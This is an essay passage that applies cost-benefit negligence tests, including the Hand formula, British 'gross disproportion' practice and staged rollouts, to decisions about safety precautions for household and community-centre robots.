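| Scanner | $2,000 | 80% | 1.25% |
| Slower speed | $2,500 | 85% | 5% |
| No hot food or drinks | $3,500 | 90% | 10% |
| No children present | $5,500 | 95% | 20% |
| Fenced work area | $9,500 | 99% | 50% |
| No use | $15,000 | 100% | An average of 2.75 injuries a year |

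Someone who compared only the top and bottom lines would give up the robot if the chance of injury was above 7.5%, because 7.5% of $200,000 is $15,000. At 10%, they would lose $15,000 of usefulness, when the scanner would have limited the total cost, including injuries, to $6,000. At 5%, they would keep the robot as sold and accept an average of $10,000 in injuries, when the scanner would have reduced the total to $4,000.

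Lost usefulness can be the largest cost of a precaution. In another of Pandya's examples, electrifying a steam railway costs $35,000 a year but drives away enthusiasts whose tickets bring in $210,000 of profit. Similarly, keeping the robot away from hot food costs almost nothing to arrange, but someone else then has to serve the soup.

Some measures work better together. Pandya changes the railway's figures so that spark catchers cost $50,000 and prevent $40,000 of damage, while a water tank costs $15,000 and prevents $12,500. Neither is worth buying alone, but the pair costs $65,000 and prevents $89,500. A speed limit can help a detector in the same way. A detector and brake that need 0.7 seconds are too slow for an arm that will hit someone in 0.5 seconds. At half the speed, the arm takes one second, so they can prevent the blow.

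Other measures make each other redundant. If a fence alone prevented 95% of injuries, a scanner behind it that prevented 80% of the rest would prevent only another 4% of all injuries. The chance of harm at which the scanner breaks even would rise from 1.25% without the fence to 25% with it. A maker therefore has to compare whole combinations of measures, then check that each part is still worth its cost.

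A precaution can also create new dangers. Perry (2024) imagines a bus driver on the way to a hospital who could slow from 50 to 30 miles an hour. Slowing down would cost the driver $50 and spare pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but a passenger who needed urgent treatment would arrive later. If the community centre sends children out to the car park while the robot works, it has to count any injuries they suffer there.

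### Hours, places and tasks

Several precautions in the table change the activity level, which courts usually leave out of negligence cases. Weil explains that judges would struggle to work out what a particular car trip was worth to the driver. They also rarely consider whether someone should have driven a small car instead of an SUV, although heavier vehicles are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit. The community centre doesn't have the same difficulty valuing the robot's jobs, because it knows which ones it would miss least.

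Care and activity should be considered together, partly because using a robot less doesn't always make people safer. Weil cites a factory example by David Gilo and Ehud Guttel that also applies to robots. Suppose the centre's robot has a 1.5% yearly chance of injuring someone at full hours. The scanner would prevent $2,400 of harm on average, so the centre would be negligent without it. If the centre cuts the hours by a third, the chance of injury falls to 1%, the scanner would prevent only $1,600 of harm, and the centre can lawfully leave it out. A court that looked only at care would miss the better arrangement, which is to run the robot at full hours with a scanner and reduce the chance of injury to 0.3%.

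### Choosing without a probability

After 100 robot-years without an injury, the centre knows only that the chance of injury is probably between zero and 3%. It can use several rules to choose a value within that range.

Under a worst-case rule, the centre picks the arrangement with the lowest total cost if the chance of injury is as high as the evidence allows. At 3%, the robot as sold costs $6,000 a year in injuries, the scanner brings the total to $3,200, and giving up the robot costs $15,000, so even under this rule the centre would choose the scanner over giving up the robot. But the result depends on how bad a case the centre considers. If it assumed one injury every year regardless of the record, it would choose the fence. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, warns that decisions based on unrealistic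 worst cases systematically overestimate risk.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule of least regret in 1951. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice for the true chance of harm. If the robot is harmless, buying the scanner wastes $2,000. If the chance is 3%, leaving the scanner off costs $6,000 instead of $3,200, a regret of $2,800. The centre picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again the scanner. If the upper limit on the chance falls below 2.5%, the centre would leave the scanner off. The rule's weakness is that it treats a dollar wasted on equipment and a dollar of injury alike, although different people may bear them.

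British workplace law favours safety more strongly. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an employer can leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The courts have never set a figure for "grossly disproportionate". As a starting point, inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) have used costs of up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public.

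HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Preventing the explosion is worth an average of £9,283, but multiplying that by a factor of ten means the company might have to spend about £93,000.

The table shows how long the community centre's robots would have to run without an injury before each rule allowed the centre to leave the scanner off. It uses the 95% upper limit as the chance of injury.

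| Rule | Injury-free robot-years needed |
|---|---|
| Least regret | 120 |
| Worst case | 240 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 2 | 480 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | 720 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | 2,400 |

After 500 injury-free years, then, a British inspector who used a factor of 3 would still expect the scanner to be installed. This seems sensible for an unexplainable robot, because the party that profits from the robot bears most of the cost of the uncertainty about it. But the choice between a factor of 2 and a factor of 10 affects the result more than most of the measurements do, and nobody can derive that choice from the data.

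The British rule also needs care when there are several measures to choose from. HSE tells inspectors to compare each option with the present situation and expects the employer to adopt the safest one whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate. At a 3% chance of injury, the whole fenced arrangement costs $9,500 and prevents $5,940 of harm, a ratio of 1.6, so the centre would have to adopt it. Yet the fence itself adds $4,000 to the cost and prevents only another $240 of harm. It looks worthwhile only because it is assessed together with the cheaper scanner. Comparing each step with the one before it, as in the menu, avoids this mistake.

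The rule doesn't usually lead to a ban. If a business can't achieve its essential purpose without a particular design, HSE can't stop the business by rejecting the design, and instead looks for ways to make the design safer. The rule applies to workplaces, including care homes, and HSE (2026) confirmed in its board minutes that employers must manage risks from AI too. A family with a robot at home would have to choose its own factor.

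### When nobody can name the harm

So far each injury has cost $200,000. If the loss could be $20 million, the scanner's break-even chance falls to 1 in 8,000 a year, and the centre would need 24,000 injury-free robot-years to rule the scanner out. If L has no limit, every precaution passes the test, and so does giving up the robot. The formula then no longer helps anyone choose, and Rachum-Twaig's doubts about it are justified.

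The average loss also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. A 1.25% chance of losing $200,000 and a 1 in 8,000 chance of losing $20 million both cost $2,500 on average, but only the larger loss would ruin most families. Markovits's *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* criticises the standard formula for ignoring the spread of possible losses.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes uncertainty, where people know what could go wrong but not how likely or severe it is, from ignorance, where they are unaware of something that matters. To deal with uncertainty, it constructs credible scenarios. If scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, for example, HSE may assume that it does and control it strictly. Designers could similarly assume that a robot will eventually carry out every command its body and software allow, and restrict those commands.

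Suppose a family would lose $50 a year in convenience by not letting its security robot control the door locks. This precaution prevents every harm the robot could cause by operating the locks, including those nobody has thought of. It is worth taking if the family believes these harms would cost more than $50 a year on average, though the family still has to guess that average. When the chance of harm is unknown, cheap, reversible precautions that prevent a whole group of harms are better value than expensive ones aimed at a single imagined accident.

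There must also be some limit on which imagined harms justify precautions. HSE invokes the precautionary principle only when evidence or a plausible account of cause and effect suggests that serious harm might occur. A robot without an internet connection can't plausibly empty its owner's bank account, so the owner needn't pay to prevent that. This test will miss harms whose causes nobody has imagined. HSE's remedy is to involve people from many disciplines and to let outsiders criticise the reasoning early. That may reduce the number of unforeseen harms, but nobody can put a value on those that remain.

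### Buying information in stages

A company that starts with a few robots or easy tasks gives up some income in return for information it can use before many people are exposed.

Suppose a company has an update for 10,000 robots, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it contains a fault. The fault would give each updated robot a 1% chance per week of injuring someone. If the update is faulty and the company installs it on all the robots at once, about 100 people will be hurt in the first week. If the company instead installs the faulty update on only 300 robots for the first week, about three people will be hurt, and there is a 95% chance that at least one injury will reveal the fault before the other robots receive the update.

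Given the 5% chance of missing the fault, a week's delay reduces the expected number of injuries from 1 to about 0.08. At $200,000 an injury, that saves about $184,000. The other 9,700 owners wait a week for the improvement, so on these figures the delay is worthwhile unless the improvement is worth more than about $19 a week to each of them. A company can therefore estimate what a stage is worth without understanding the fault, although it has to guess how common such faults are.

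The calculation assumes that owners report injuries promptly and that the 300 homes resemble the rest. It also treats the three injuries as acceptable, which they wouldn't be if the fault killed people. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that physical contact can be irreversible. An early stage should therefore use dummies, weak arms or soft objects, so that the company can learn how the robot behaves from mistakes that do no lasting damage. But the company should expect to learn less about the final use, because a year of folding towels with a weak arm provides little evidence about pouring boiling water with a strong one.

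A serious accident may also end a trial before it has produced an answer. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) describes a similar problem for robots exploring dangerous places. In its experiments, a robot that fails along its route makes no further observations, so a risky route can yield less information than the planner expected. A company testing home robots therefore has a practical reason for caution as well as a moral one.

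Before each stage, the company should write down the result that would allow it to continue. *ROBOGATE* (2026) observes that software engineers routinely use a strict pass-or-fail check before release, but that robotics has no established equivalent. It proposes a check that estimates where a policy fails and uses those estimates, with their margins of error, to set limits on how the robot may operate. The community centre could do something simpler, such as keeping the scanner on every robot until the stop records cover 240 robot-years and deciding in advance how many near misses would be too many. If the maker changes the policy before then, the centre may have to start counting again.

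### Who pays, and who supplies the figures

A precaution can fail the Hand formula because its total cost is too high, even if each person would pay very little. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* discusses the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car that lacked an $11 safety feature to prevent deadly explosions. Ford argued that adding the feature to all the cars would cost $137 million and prevent only $49.5 million of harm, but the jury still found Ford negligent. The article proposes comparing individuals before adding up totals, starting with the person who would pay the most for the precaution and the person who faces the greatest expected loss without it.

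Suppose padding costs $20 a robot and a company sells 10,000 robots. In 100 of the homes, someone uses a wheelchair that puts their head at the height of the robot's arm, and each wheelchair user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million injury. The padding fails the usual cost-benefit test because it would cost $200,000 to prevent $100,000 of expected harm. But comparing individuals instead of totals favours the padding, because each buyer would pay only $20, while each wheelchair user faces an expected loss of $1,000.

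The company could target the measure more precisely by padding only the robots in those 100 homes, for $2,000 in total. HSE similarly expects employers to consider whether a measure that is too expensive to apply everywhere is practicable where the risk is greatest. Padding only those robots requires the company to know who lives in each home, and it wouldn't protect a visitor who uses a wheelchair. When the company can't tell where the risk is concentrated, the comparison between individuals is a good reason to pad every robot. The comparison is less helpful for expensive measures, because some of the buyers paying for them may be poor.

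Weil objects that even a court that applies the formula perfectly leaves some of the risk with people who gain nothing from the activity. After 500 injury-free years, the community centre could reasonably leave the scanner off. A robot might still cause up to $1,200 of harm a year on average, and a visitor who had never used the robot could suffer it. Strict liability would make the centre or the maker pay for the remaining injuries, but who pays is a separate question from which precautions are worth taking.

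Companies also supply most of the figures. Suppose the maker's $2,000 estimate for the scanner includes $1,200 for a redesign it had already planned. The real cost is $800, and the break-even chance falls from 1.25% to 0.5%. The upper limit of 0.6% after 500 injury-free years is now above the break-even chance, so it is no longer low enough to reject the scanner. To guard against this, HSE's checklist requires companies to count only the costs necessary for the measure and subtract any savings it brings. HSE also ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure, and expects the company to show how the result changes when uncertain figures change.

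A company could abuse the probability in the same way, because it will find few injuries if it doesn't look for them. Htin proposes that businesses using AI report serious failures and near misses to a central database, so that an accident involving one company's robots provides evidence about the risk from other companies' robots. Insurers could collect similar records. Without such records, a court should be suspicious of a precise-looking probability, and the company should at least show the range of probabilities over which its decision would stay the same.

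Even honest estimates may not decide a lawsuit. Pandya notes that American judges don't usually instruct juries in the Hand formula, and that Judge Hand warned that its terms are hard to quantify. The comparison is probably more useful to designers and operators before an accident than to a jury after one.

### When to refuse

Refusing a use is the right choice when every precaution that still allows it leaves more expected harm than the use is worth. For a robot that carries sleeping infants upstairs, a fence would defeat the purpose, and moving slowly wouldn't stop the robot from dropping a child. If the service is worth $500 a year to the parents and a fall would cost $5 million, the chance of a fall must be below 1 in 10,000 a year for the use to be worthwhile. The maker would need about 30,000 robot-years without a fall to show that, and could collect some of this evidence with weighted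 dummies on real staircases. Until it has enough, parents should carry their own infants, which takes little effort and leaves the robot free to do other jobs.

Some risks may be too high whatever the benefit. HSE's guideline for the highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation as an excuse for exceeding a tolerable level. If a robot's maker can't bring the risk of a use below such a limit, or can't safely find out whether it has, an operator should refuse that use even if its benefits outweigh its harms on average.

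The case for refusal is also strong when a mistake could be severe and irreversible, nobody can limit what the robot is able to do, and people have a reasonable alternative. It is much weaker when people would be worse off without the robot, as some patients might be without a robot that lifts them. Anyone who refuses a robot should specify which use they are refusing and what evidence would justify reconsidering the decision.
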